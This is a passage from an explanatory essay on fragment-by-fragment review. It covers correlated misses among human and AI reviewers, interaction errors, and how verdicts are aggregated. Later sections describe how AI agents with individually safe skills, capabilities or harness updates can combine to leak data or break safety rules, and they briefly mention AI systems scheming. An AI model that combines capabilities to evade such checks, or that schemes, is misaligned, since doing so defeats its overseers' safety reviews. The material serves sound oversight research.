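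The experiment did not test the effect of an earlier approval, which matters more for repeated sign-offs. Reviewers can learn where to look from an earlier comment, but may take an approval as a sign that there is nothing to find. Spadini and colleagues cite an observational study by Thongtanunam and Hassan of tens of thousands of code changes in two open-source projects. In that study, how often reviewers voted the same way as earlier reviewers was associated with how prone the change was to defects, although other factors mattered more. Reviewers could get the benefit of reminders without this risk if they saw which kinds of error have turned up elsewhere in the artifact, but not earlier verdicts on the fragment they are reviewing.

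### AI reviewers with the same blind spots

An organisation can repeat an AI review cheaply by running the same model again. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested repeated review on 110 faulty Python functions that had passed one set of tests but failed another, hidden set. One reading by GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 10.7 per cent of them on average. Eight readings together flagged 30 per cent, compared with the roughly 60 per cent they would have flagged if they had been independent. The eight readings also wrongly flagged 16 per cent of a sample of correct functions.

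Adding other models helped, but twenty readings by models from three groups still flagged only 48 per cent of the 110 faulty functions, along with 36 per cent of the correct ones. Two AI raters later judged that for 44 of the 57 faulty functions that every reading missed, the written specification did not settle what the function should have done. If the raters were right, much of the problem lay in the instructions. Adding reviewers with the same instructions is a poor remedy for that, although some readings did flag other functions with the same problem.

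Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of models from different companies overlap. Nine models from seven developers answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time.

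The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes, which for *k* models is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.39). Nine models give about 2.2 effective votes, and the number stays below 2.6 however many models are added. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops, the same formula gave about 2.6 effective votes.

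The number of effective votes measures how much a panel gains by averaging its opinions. It can't replace *k* in the formula for errors left, because that formula assumes one objection is enough to catch an error. In the example with easy and hard errors, ten reviewers have only 2.3 effective votes but leave 28 errors, while three independent reviewers would leave 128.

The models' errors in Kohli's study also had little to do with how difficult people found the questions. Human disagreement explained only about 7 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would have achieved, or 14 per cent on a finer measure. The models therefore share mistakes on questions that people don't find especially confusing, which is a reason to include people among the reviewers. But the task was judging sentences, and many of the models are now old.

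Choosing models from different developers can reduce shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors are more similar among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. If more accurate models continue to make more similar errors, each model will miss fewer errors, but a second model will catch a smaller share of those the first one missed.

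Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much diversity is worth. If two reviewers miss errors at rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the probability that both miss an error is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

One study tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models on statements known to be true or false, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read another way.

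In the running example, two reviewers each miss 40 per cent of the 2,000 errors, and the correlation between their misses is 0.36, so 493 errors are expected to remain. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that number to 445. Raising both detection rates from 60 to 70 per cent, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 331. An organisation that has to choose should usually prefer a reviewer who catches clearly more errors to one who only misses different ones.

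Shared misses matter less when reviewers rarely miss anything. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed small modules of code that describes digital circuits, and eleven of them missed at most 3.5 per cent of the bugs. All twelve failed on only one module, whose specification did not match the reference design. False alarms were the bigger problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no bugs but rejected 13 per cent of the correct modules. At that rate, it would wrongly reject more than 1,000 of the 10,000 fragments in the example, since at least 8,000 are sound. These were self-contained modules with clear faults, so the low miss rates may not carry over to fragments of a large system.

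### Estimating the errors that remain

Nobody knows in advance that an artifact contains 2,000 errors. Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, is one way to estimate the total. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then count the marked fish in a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

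Errors that both reviewers find correspond to marked fish that are caught again. If one reviewer finds *n*₁ errors, the other finds *n*₂, and *c* of these are the same, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂ / *c*. Suppose two people, or two separate rounds of reviewers, each find 1,200 of the 2,000 errors. If their misses are independent, about 720 errors will be found by both, and the formula gives 1,200 × 1,200 / 720 = 2,000. Together they have found 1,680 different errors, so the estimate is correct and 320 are left.

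When some errors are easy to find and others are hard, each round again finds 1,200, but 900 of these are now the same because both rounds find most of the easy ones. The estimated total drops to 1,600. The two rounds have found 1,500 different errors, so the estimate implies that 100 are left, when the true number is 500. The estimate is too low because the method assumes that a large overlap means the two rounds have found nearly everything.

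The estimate leaves out errors that no reviewer can see. If 200 of the 2,000 errors are invisible and reviewers catch two-thirds of the rest, the formula gives a total of 1,800, which is the number of visible errors. Ecologists have methods that allow for some animals being harder to catch than others, but none of them can count animals that never enter a trap.

Porter and colleagues tried capture-recapture and abandoned it for a different reason. Their reviewers often found no defects in common, which is likely when each piece of code has only a few, so *c* was zero and the formula gave no estimate. Pooling results from thousands of fragments would largely solve this problem, but it would not correct for correlated misses. When reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. It is a good reason to keep reviewing if it is high, but only weak evidence that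 the work is finished if it is low.

### Stricter limits for the parts

Financial auditors have a rule for errors that are acceptable one at a time but not in total. A large company's accounts combine those of many subsidiaries, or components, and different teams often audit different components. Auditors set a threshold called materiality, above which a misstatement could reasonably change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. They don't try to find every mistake, so they plan their work around a lower figure, performance materiality, to leave room for the ones they miss.

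ISA 600, the international standard for group audits, adds a further margin. Its revised version, which applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2023, defines aggregation risk as the probability that undetected and uncorrected misstatements together exceed materiality for the accounts as a whole. To reduce this risk, auditors must set each component's performance materiality below the group's.

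Suppose a group has 20 subsidiaries, a materiality of £10 million and a performance materiality of £7 million. An undetected overstatement of £600,000 in one subsidiary would hardly matter, but the same overstatement in all 20 would add up to £12 million. If every team worked to the group's £7 million limit, none would have much reason to look for errors of that size.

The standard allows the component limits to add up to more than the group's limit. Misstatements are unlikely to reach the limit in every subsidiary at once, and an overstatement in one may offset an understatement in another. If the 20 errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, their total would typically be around £2.7 million. But if head office has given every subsidiary the same wrong accounting instruction, or is pressing them all to report higher profits, the errors go in the same direction and add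 up to the full £12 million. Auditors who set component limits therefore also have to judge how far the errors are likely to share a cause.

Software bugs and mistakes in a specification have no common unit like pounds, and they rarely cancel each other out. An organisation can still apply the principle by deciding how many errors are acceptable in the whole artifact, then working out how reliable each fragment has to be. In the example, leaving at most ten errors would take six independent reviews of every fragment, or thirteen if half of the errors are hard to see.

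## Errors that no single fragment shows

Adding reviewers to each fragment reduces local errors but not interaction errors, because each reviewer still sees only that fragment.

An error can exist in a whole without being in any one part. In one small puzzle, lines join each of three dots to the other two, and every dot must be red or blue, with joined dots in different colours. Any one line can meet this rule, with a red dot at one end and a blue dot at the other. All three lines can't meet it at once, because with only two colours, two of the three dots must share one, and a line joins every pair.

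The same thing can happen in a specification. Suppose a plant has three valves, each open or shut. One rule requires valves A and B to be in different states, a second requires this of B and C, and a third requires it of A and C. If three reviewers each receive one rule, each can truthfully report that the valves can obey it. Someone who reads any two of the rules together will also find no fault. For example, the valves can obey the first two if A and C are open and B is shut. Only someone who reads all three rules can discover that no plant could meet the specification.

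An error of this kind can involve any number of fragments. For example, a design might have 101 valves in a ring and a rule for each neighboring pair that one valve must be open and the other shut. Alternating open and shut valves around the ring can satisfy any 100 of these rules, but no arrangement satisfies all 101, because 101 is odd. A perfectly attentive reviewer could therefore read 100 of the rules and have no reason to object.

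Checking pairs is enough if somebody has already chosen the settings. However the three valves are set, at least two of them match, and whoever checks that pair will see the conflict. A finished program settles many choices that a specification leaves open, so conflicts that appear only in large combinations of fragments are a greater concern when reviewing specifications than when reviewing programs.

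### Dangers that need several conditions

Some dangers arise only when several harmless things come together. Suppose one AI agent can read a company's customer files but can't send anything out, and another can send messages but can't read files. Neither can leak the files alone, but they can if they work together.

In the model used in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026), an agent has a set of capabilities, and rules state which capabilities together unlock another. A set is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never unlocks a forbidden capability. Spera proves that combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one.

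The proof needs only three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, where *f* is forbidden, and one rule, that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together unlock *f*. An agent with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ is safe because the rule requires both, but two agents with one each can reach *f* together.

The mathematics is modest. Spera describes the counterexample as intentionally minimal and acknowledges that the phenomenon was already known in logic and in computer security, where researchers have long studied how attackers combine permissions to gain privileges. A provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so Spera has a commercial interest in the subject.

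If every rule has only one condition, checking the agents separately is enough. Anything the pair can reach then traces back through a chain of single steps to one starting capability, and the agent with that capability could have got there alone. But rules with several conditions are common. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found that 42.6 per cent included a step that needed more than one earlier result or ability. These were ordinary steps in ordinary tasks, so the figure does not measure how often such dependencies are dangerous.

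Another of Spera's results seems to be mistaken. Spera classifies the problem of deciding whether a set of capabilities is unsafe while every smaller part of it is safe as computationally hard (coNP-complete). But the same paper gives a fast method for working out everything a set can reach, and applying it to the full set, then again with each member left out in turn, solves the problem. A single combination is therefore easy to check when somebody has written down the rules, and the difficulty comes from the large number of combinations.

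### How many combinations there are

The 10,000 fragments of the running example form 49,995,000 pairs and about 167 billion triples. No organisation could review them all, but most contain fragments that have nothing to do with each other. If each fragment is connected to ten others, only 50,000 pairs matter (10,000 × 10 / 2, since each connection has two ends), and connections link all three fragments in at most 450,000 triples.

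If 1 per cent of those 50,000 pairs conflict, there are 500 interaction errors. Single-fragment reviews remove none of them, no matter how many are done. After two independent rounds, 320 local errors remain, so the interaction errors already outnumber them.

The organisation could also ask people to review the connected pairs. Reviewing each pair once would take five times as many reviews as reviewing each fragment once, and at a detection rate of 60 per cent, reviewers would still miss 200 of the 500 errors. The organisers would also need a complete list of connected pairs, because nobody would review a pair that was missing from it. Dividing the artifact into smaller fragments makes that list longer.

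### Code changes that pass alone and fail together

The 1 per cent in this example is an assumption, but engineers at Uber, the ride-hailing company, have measured a comparable rate for changes to code. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) analyses nine months of changes to the company's Android and iOS repositories. At Uber, a programmer's colleagues approve each change before it joins the shared code.

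The researchers treated pending changes as potentially conflicting if they touched the same logical part of a repository. A group of these changes had a real conflict if the earlier ones worked together and the last one worked by itself, but combining them all broke the build or failed a test. Checking the last change alone could not have revealed the problem.

The chance of a real conflict was 5 per cent with two pending changes and 40 per cent with sixteen. If the last change had an independent 5 per cent chance of conflicting with each of the other fifteen, the chance of at least one conflict would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 per cent.

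The lower figure suggests that conflicts are clustered. If a few changes to widely used code conflict with many others and most changes conflict with none, the average rate per pair can be 5 per cent while many groups have no conflict. Uber's definition may also lower the figure, because it excludes groups in which the earlier changes had already broken something. Either way, a rate measured on pairs does not reliably predict the rate in larger groups. If conflicts were independent, a rate of about 3.3 per cent per pair would have produced the 40 per cent that Uber observed.

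Some problems involve far more than two changes. Shortly before Uber launched a new version of its app for riders, engineers merged hundreds of changes within minutes. Each had passed its own tests, but together they made the app's performance substantially worse, and engineers spent several hours finding the ones responsible. A slowdown can build up from changes that each slow the app too little to fail a test, much like the small misstatements that auditors allow for.

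An approval also becomes less reliable while a change waits to be merged. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues found that a change based on a version of the code one to ten hours old had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of breaking the shared code. Uber responded by building a queue that tests pending changes together before merging them.

These rates include only conflicts that a compiler or an automated test detects. They also apply to new changes to the same part of a repository, which are more likely to conflict than two old pieces of code that have worked together for years. If 5 per cent of the 50,000 connected pairs in the running example conflicted, there would be 2,500 interaction errors, more than the 2,000 local errors at the start.

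### Updates to AI agents

AI agents raise a newer form of the same problem. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the surrounding software that includes its memory, prompts (standing instructions), skills (reusable procedures) and tools. Some agents now update parts of their harness themselves as they gain experience, so a memory that passed a safety check last week may be combined with a new tool today.

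*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether updates that are safe individually can be unsafe together. In its example, an agent handles bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group allowed to use the accounts in the agent's memory, and another adds a new account to that memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

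The researchers tested pairs of updates that affected different parts of the harness. For each pair, they ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. A pair was eligible only if the agent was safe in the first three cases and could still do its job with either update alone. They recorded a failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates and its actions showed that the combination was responsible. For triples, they compared eight versions of the agent, and every smaller combination had to be safe.

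| Benchmark | Size of combination | Tried | Eligible | Failed together | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Pairs | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Pairs | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | Pairs | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |
| AgentDojo | Triples | 540 | 138 | 15 | 10.9% |
| Agent Security Bench | Triples | 681 | 578 | 3 | 0.5% |

The rates differ by a factor of about ten, largely because of how the researchers constructed the cases. On AgentDojo, they used 60 variants of a single banking task, in which a user asks the agent to calculate a refund. They paired one tool update with each of ten others, one to memory and nine to prompts, so the same tool appears in all 600 pairs. The 22 failures may therefore have only a few causes.

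Agent Security Bench covered a much wider range of material, with 47 tasks for ten agents in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Each agent gained one tool that could do something consequential, such as shut down a system. The researchers generated the updates from one task and tested them on the same agent's other tasks. Many of those tasks probably gave the agent little reason to use the new tool, which would explain the low rate. The rate for Agent-SafetyBench is very unreliable because it is based on only 11 eligible pairs.

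The researchers fixed the list of pairs before looking at the joint results, so they did not pick out the failures afterwards. The updates came from ordinary learning methods, with no attacker involved. But the researchers deliberately created situations in which updates could affect each other, used a single language model (Qwen3-32B), and state that they were not trying to estimate how common such failures are in deployed agents. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these failures occur without anyone intending them, but a poor guide to how often they occur.

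The triples are more troubling because in 18 cases, somebody could have tested every update and every pair of updates, found nothing wrong, and still had an unsafe agent. Testing all the triples soon becomes impractical. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the number of combinations that take at most one item from each part of the harness. With 100 saved items in each of three parts, there are 1,030,000 combinations of two or three items, and every new item adds another 10,200.

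A test of the complete agent can miss these failures too. Two updates may coexist for months before a user makes a request that involves both. The researchers therefore propose a monitor that checks combinations while the agent is running.

### Pairs of agent skills

Spera's theorem doesn't establish how often harmless parts make a dangerous whole. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate this using ClawHub, a public registry of skills that users can download for their AI agents. An agent can usually use all its installed skills in the same session.

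The researchers collected 1,520 skills and used a program to label each with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the internet. They listed ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. An agent that can both read files and send data, for example, could leak private documents. The program flagged 869 skills that each had a forbidden combination. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, and in 47,075 of these (22 per cent) the two skills together had a forbidden combination.

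These 47,075 pairs are candidates for closer inspection. The program searched for telltale words and fragments of code, and its designers preferred false alarms to misses. It could label a skill as able to read files just because its description mentioned reading them. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 200 warnings, 20 for each forbidden combination, to see how many were justified. Two AI models assessed each warning and a person made the final decision. After weighting for how common each combination was, the team estimated that 18 per cent of the warnings pointed to a real risk, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 11 to 27 per cent.

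That is a share of warnings, and one pair of skills can trigger several. If the estimate is right, at most 6.8 per cent of all the pairs carry a real risk, meaning that an agent with both skills could do harm. The researchers suggest about 4 per cent, but this rests on an assumption about how warnings for the same pair overlap. The figures do not measure how often any agent has done harm. An agent that keeps its skills apart or asks permission before sending data would be safer.

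The study also shows the limits of checking pairs. A computer can check 211,575 pairs quickly once somebody has written down what to look for. But people would then have to review 47,075 flagged pairs, and more than four in five warnings would be false alarms. The check would also miss any dangerous combination that is not on the list of ten or that takes three skills to complete.

### Faults at interfaces

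In older studies of software faults, many of the faults were at interfaces, the places where one part of a program uses another. This doesn't show that interaction errors are extremely common, because a fault at an interface may be visible to someone who reads only one of the two parts.

Basili and Perricone (1982), in *Software Errors and Complexity*, studied 215 errors in a program of about 90,000 lines for planning satellite missions. They classed 39 per cent as interface errors, more than any other type. These were errors involving anything a module used from outside itself, such as an incorrect call to another routine. A module here is a named routine, usually shorter than 200 lines. As with the orbiter's units, a reviewer with a good description of the other routine could find such a mistake without seeing that routine's code.

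When the researchers in the same study combined errors that came from the same underlying mistake, they found that 89 per cent of the mistakes needed a change to only one module. A mistake that can be fixed in one module may still be impossible to notice without reading another. The swapped arguments in Baum's experiment needed a correction in only one place, but reviewers had to compare two places to notice them. Neither the 39 per cent nor the 89 per cent is the share of errors that a module's reviewer could have found.

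Basili and Perricone attributed 48 per cent of the errors to requirements or specifications that were wrong or that a programmer had misinterpreted. Reviewers can catch a misinterpretation by comparing the code with the specification, but if the specification itself is wrong, that comparison will lead them to approve the code. The study does not separate the two cases.

It also found more errors per line in small modules. Modules of up to 50 executable lines had 16 errors per thousand lines, while those of more than 200 had 6.4. The researchers thought the most plausible reason was that interface errors are spread evenly over modules of all sizes, so a short module has more of them per line. If so, dividing a program into smaller modules creates more places for errors. The researchers also said that the large modules may have contained more undiscovered errors.

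*An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults*, by Perry and Evangelist, found an even higher share of interface faults, 68 per cent, in a large real-time system. That figure is reported in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (Perry and Stieg, 1992), whose own survey is more useful here because its categories are narrower. Perry and Stieg asked developers at AT&T about faults found while testing a new release of a very large program. By then, three to five people had formally reviewed each piece of code.

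Among the design and coding faults, 11.4 per cent came from interfaces that were badly structured or impossible to understand. A reviewer of one fragment has a fair chance of noticing that. Four other categories come much closer to interaction errors:

- unexpected dependencies on other parts of the system (8.0 per cent)
- poor coordination between changes (4.9 per cent)
- unexpected dependencies on work in progress for other releases (4.4 per cent)
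- unknowingly involving other parts of the system (0.7 per cent)

Together they make up 18 per cent. A reviewer with better documentation could have seen some of these faults, so the share that no reviewer of a single part could have seen is probably smaller. Developers also answered from memory, up to nine months after they had fixed the fault, and about a third of the questionnaires never came back.

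Once people tested the system, developers could reproduce 78 per cent of the faults caused by unexpected dependencies at will, slightly more than the 73 per cent for simple logic errors. However, 38 per cent of the dependency faults took more than five days to fix, compared with 4 per cent of the logic errors. A fault can therefore be obvious in the assembled system and slow to fix, even though several people approved the code that contains it.

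*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined 87 safety-related errors in the software of the Voyager spacecraft and 122 in that of Galileo. All of them were found during integration and system testing, when engineers put the parts together. Such testing would reveal errors in how the parts interact, but also errors within a single part that earlier checks had missed. How many were of each kind cannot be determined from the totals alone.

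Work can also be divided between organisations. Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, studied failures between cloud systems that separate teams developed. Such a failure can occur when two systems handle the same data differently, even if each does what its developers intended.

### How many conditions a failure needs

If interaction errors rarely involved more than a few fragments, organisers could concentrate on small groups of fragments. The nearest evidence comes from software testing. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to hold at once for a program to fail. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software.

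In the 109 medical device recalls that gave enough detail to analyse, testing every pair of settings would have revealed 97 per cent of the faults, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions together. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions were enough to cause more than 70 per cent of the failures, and none needed more than six. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a later summary from the US standards agency NIST, reports the same pattern in other kinds of software.

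However, these conditions are inputs and settings, which don't correspond to fragments. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a microwave oven whose control module fails when the power is set to high and the time to 20 minutes. The failure needs two conditions, but one reviewer could find the fault by reading one module. A single setting can also cause a failure that involves many modules. The results make it plausible that most interaction errors involve few fragments, but nobody has established this by counting fragments. The counts also cover only reported failures, and a failure that needs ten conditions at once might not have happened yet.

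Testers also have an advantage over readers. A single test of a device with 20 inputs tries 190 pairs of settings, while a person who reads two fragments together checks one pair. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that if each input has ten possible values, about 20,000 tests would cover all of the more than 48 million combinations of four settings.

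## Turning many verdicts into one

To reach a decision about the artifact, someone has to settle disagreements between people who reviewed the same fragment, then work out what the verdicts on separate fragments imply about the whole.

### Joining rules

The usual rules for a single fragment are to stop it if any reviewer objects or to stop it only if most do. The table compares these rules for three reviewers who judge independently.

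| | One reviewer | Three reviewers, one objection enough | Three reviewers, majority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught if each reviewer's detection rate is 60% | 60% | 94% | 65% |
| Errors caught if it is 36% | 36% | 74% | 30% |
| Sound fragments stopped if each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% | 10% | 27% | 3% |

A majority vote prevents most false alarms but adds little to detection, and reduces it when most reviewers miss the error. Only 36 per cent of Fregnan's reviewers found the discount bug when its file came last. A majority vote of three such reviewers would catch it less often than one reviewer alone, and a vote of nine would catch it only 19 per cent of the time. By Condorcet's jury theorem, adding independent voters makes a majority more reliable if each voter is right more than half the time, but less reliable if each is usually wrong.

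The strictest rule accepts the whole artifact only if every fragment passes. If reviewers wrongly object to 1 per cent of sound fragments, a flawless artifact of 10,000 fragments will draw about 100 objections, so the rule works only if someone can investigate objections and overturn them. Accepting the artifact when most fragments pass would be absurd for a spacecraft's software, where a single faulty program can end the mission, but it is reasonable for some kinds of evidence. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug found a benefit, the drug may well work even if a few of them are flawed.

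Reviewers can also estimate the probability that each fragment is sound, and the organisers can multiply the estimates. Three fragments at 90 per cent each give a 73 per cent chance that all three are sound. This is valid only if faults in different fragments are unrelated. If they are related, the figure could be as low as 70 per cent, if the faults never coincide, or as high as 90 per cent, if they always do. With 100 fragments at 99 per cent each, multiplying gives 37 per cent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 99 per cent. These calculations leave out interaction errors.

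### Majorities that contradict each other

Voting has a stranger problem when several people review the same fragments. Suppose an artifact is sound if fragments A and B both are, and three reviewers judge them as follows.

| | Is A sound? | Is B sound? | Are both sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

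Even when each reviewer is consistent, the majority can approve A, approve B and reject "A and B". List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, discuss the same pattern in a court whose judges must decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. The defendant is found liable if the judges vote on each of those questions, but not if they vote directly on liability. If three reviewers each reject a different one of three fragments, every fragment passes by two votes to one, although all three reviewers think the artifact is faulty.

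List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can always avoid such contradictions if it lets members hold any consistent set of views, counts all members equally, and settles every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. Fragment review avoids the contradiction because reviewers never vote on the complete artifact, so any conflict goes unnoticed.

How often majorities conflict depends on how reviewers' views are distributed. If each of three reviewers is equally likely to approve both fragments, only A, only B or neither, the contradiction arises in 6 cases out of 64, or 9 per cent, and in very large groups this rises towards 25 per cent. List (2001), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, proves that under other assumptions the probability approaches 100 per cent or zero as the group grows. With two fragments, it approaches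 100 per cent if each reviewer is more likely than not to approve each fragment, but less likely than not to approve both. List suggests that the problem is more common than Condorcet's paradox, in which majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

Good reviewers can easily meet that condition. Suppose both fragments are sound and each reviewer has an independent 70 per cent chance of approving each one. Only 49 per cent will approve both, so a large group will almost always approve each fragment but narrowly, and wrongly, reject the pair. With 10,000 sound fragments, most reviewers would object to something unless they judged each fragment correctly more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

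This argument for voting on fragments assumes that most reviewers judge each fragment correctly. If most of them miss the same error, the vote on that fragment will be wrong. The argument also assumes that an artifact is sound if all its fragments are. When fragments can conflict, somebody has to judge separately whether they fit together.

### Believing every page but not the book

A similar problem arises for one person, without any vote. In the preface paradox, which the philosopher David Makinson described in 1965, an author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one. The author also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, and says in the preface that this one surely does. Both attitudes seem reasonable, but if the preface is true, at least one statement in the book is false.

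Suppose the book has 300 pages and the author is 99 per cent sure that each is correct. If errors on different pages are unrelated, the chance that the whole book is correct is about 5 per cent. The author therefore has good reason to doubt that the book is free of errors, despite having good reason to believe any particular page.

Philosophers disagree about what to give up. Some reject the principle that anyone who reasonably believes two things may also believe them together. Others deny that a high probability is enough for belief. An organisation that collects sign-offs doesn't have to settle this, but it shouldn't combine them as if they were established facts. Mathematicians can safely combine statements that a computer has proved from the same assumptions, but each sign-off carries a small risk of error, and these risks accumulate.

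### Ought's experiment with film reviews

The main historical test of combining verdicts used film reviews. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), by Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues at the research organisation Ought, examined whether people who each see one step of an argument can together judge the whole.

For each trial, an expert read a film review and wrote a claim that was very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false. In the largest arguments, several subclaims supported the main claim, and short quotations from the review supported each subclaim. Another expert added quotations intended to undermine each step.

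The judges did not see the review. Some saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, so this experiment did include a check on how the parts fitted together. An argument passed only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 of these largest arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. They contained 207 steps, and the judges made 1,552 judgements on them. People who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance.

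Several judges gave a percentage for each step, and these often differed widely. The researchers therefore had to choose which percentage to use, such as the median or one near the lowest, and how high it had to be for the step to pass. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

| Judgement used for each step | Passing mark | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
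|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (close to the lowest) | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

At the setting in the top row, the method accepted 10 true claims and one false one, but rejected 14 true ones. The researchers chose this setting after seeing the data, so it would probably do worse on new arguments. At the two lower settings, four in ten accepted claims were false, and accuracy was barely better than the 0.51 from rejecting every claim.

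Both of the better settings rely on roughly the most sceptical judge for each step, so one strong objection could be enough to reject an argument. This fits the earlier calculation about voting. The judges tended to believe claims even when they were false, so averaging their views would have let more false claims through.

The researchers examined the nine false claims that passed with the 25th percentile and a passing mark of 50 per cent. In eight, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing, and in eight the steps were too complex, so most had both problems. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, the ban and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history,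 and the judges didn't notice that nothing connected the excitement to the politics.

In other cases, a quotation seemed to support a claim that the rest of the review contradicted. One expert argued that a film was about high-school activists and quoted passages that called them "rich kids" and "brats". The critic meant immature people in their twenties, and mentioned elsewhere in the review that one had graduated from college. The second expert could reply only with short quotations, and none was enough to correct the impression. The researchers describe these as cases where someone who saw only the quotation would think the claim more than 60 per cent likely, but someone who had read the whole review would think it less than 10 per cent likely. This is an interaction error, because the quotation is accurate and misleads only without its context.

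The method also rejected 12 true claims at this setting. The evidence for half of them was indirect or ambiguous. In one review, a paragraph describes how a decent woman puts up with one rude person after another. The paragraph as a whole conveys that the critic liked the film, but no single sentence does.

The experiment was small and in some ways easier than real fragment review, since Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited short arguments. Even so, it didn't show that further division helped. Arguments that went straight from quotations to the main claim did about as well, with an accuracy of 0.65 at their best setting.

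Disagreement among judges is also a problem for plans to supervise AI research by dividing it into subtasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current schemes assume one person can judge each subtask correctly. But experts may disagree even about a narrow question, such as how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). Dividing the work still helps if the subtasks are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has established how far this is true of AI research.

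### Omissions

AI judges also overlook missing material when they check an answer piece by piece. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave language models a question, a complete reference answer and a second answer to grade. Some instructions had the model split the second answer into claims and check each one against the reference. Others had it judge the second answer as a whole, or split the reference instead and check whether the second answer covered each part.

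One set of 200 questions came from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous questions with several correct answers. For each question, Zhang included an answer that left out about half of the correct material. The models classified these answers as incomplete at the following rates.

| | Checking the answer's claims | Judging the answer as a whole | Checking the reference's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | 70% | 95% |
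| GPT-4.1 | 16% | 47% | 87% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 13% | 46% | 75% |

Checking claims one by one can miss an omission, because an incomplete answer can consist entirely of true claims. When an answer is false, the error is in a claim that the judge checks, and on a set of common misconceptions, claim-by-claim checking did at least as well as judging the whole answer.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because only the instructions for judging the whole answer mentioned completeness. Adding it to the claim-checking instructions made little difference in a smaller test. More importantly, Zhang shortened the answers mechanically, and some still answered the question well enough. Zhang personally labelled a sample of 60 answers and judged nine of the supposedly incomplete ones acceptable. On that sample, checking claim by claim did slightly better than judging the whole answer. Organisers therefore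 have to decide whether an omission counts as an error. If it does, reviewers need a list of what the whole should contain.

The results for people are less clear. In *Evalet* (2025), participants tried to correct faulty AI evaluations of advertisements and horror stories. For advertisements, they succeeded 77 per cent of the time when the interface divided the texts into fragments and 73 per cent when it showed whole texts. For horror stories, the figures were 25 and 38 per cent. The margins of error overlap in both comparisons, though it would make sense for division to do more harm to stories, which depend on build-up. Participants who had the fragments also often went back to the whole texts.

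### Building a whole from approved parts

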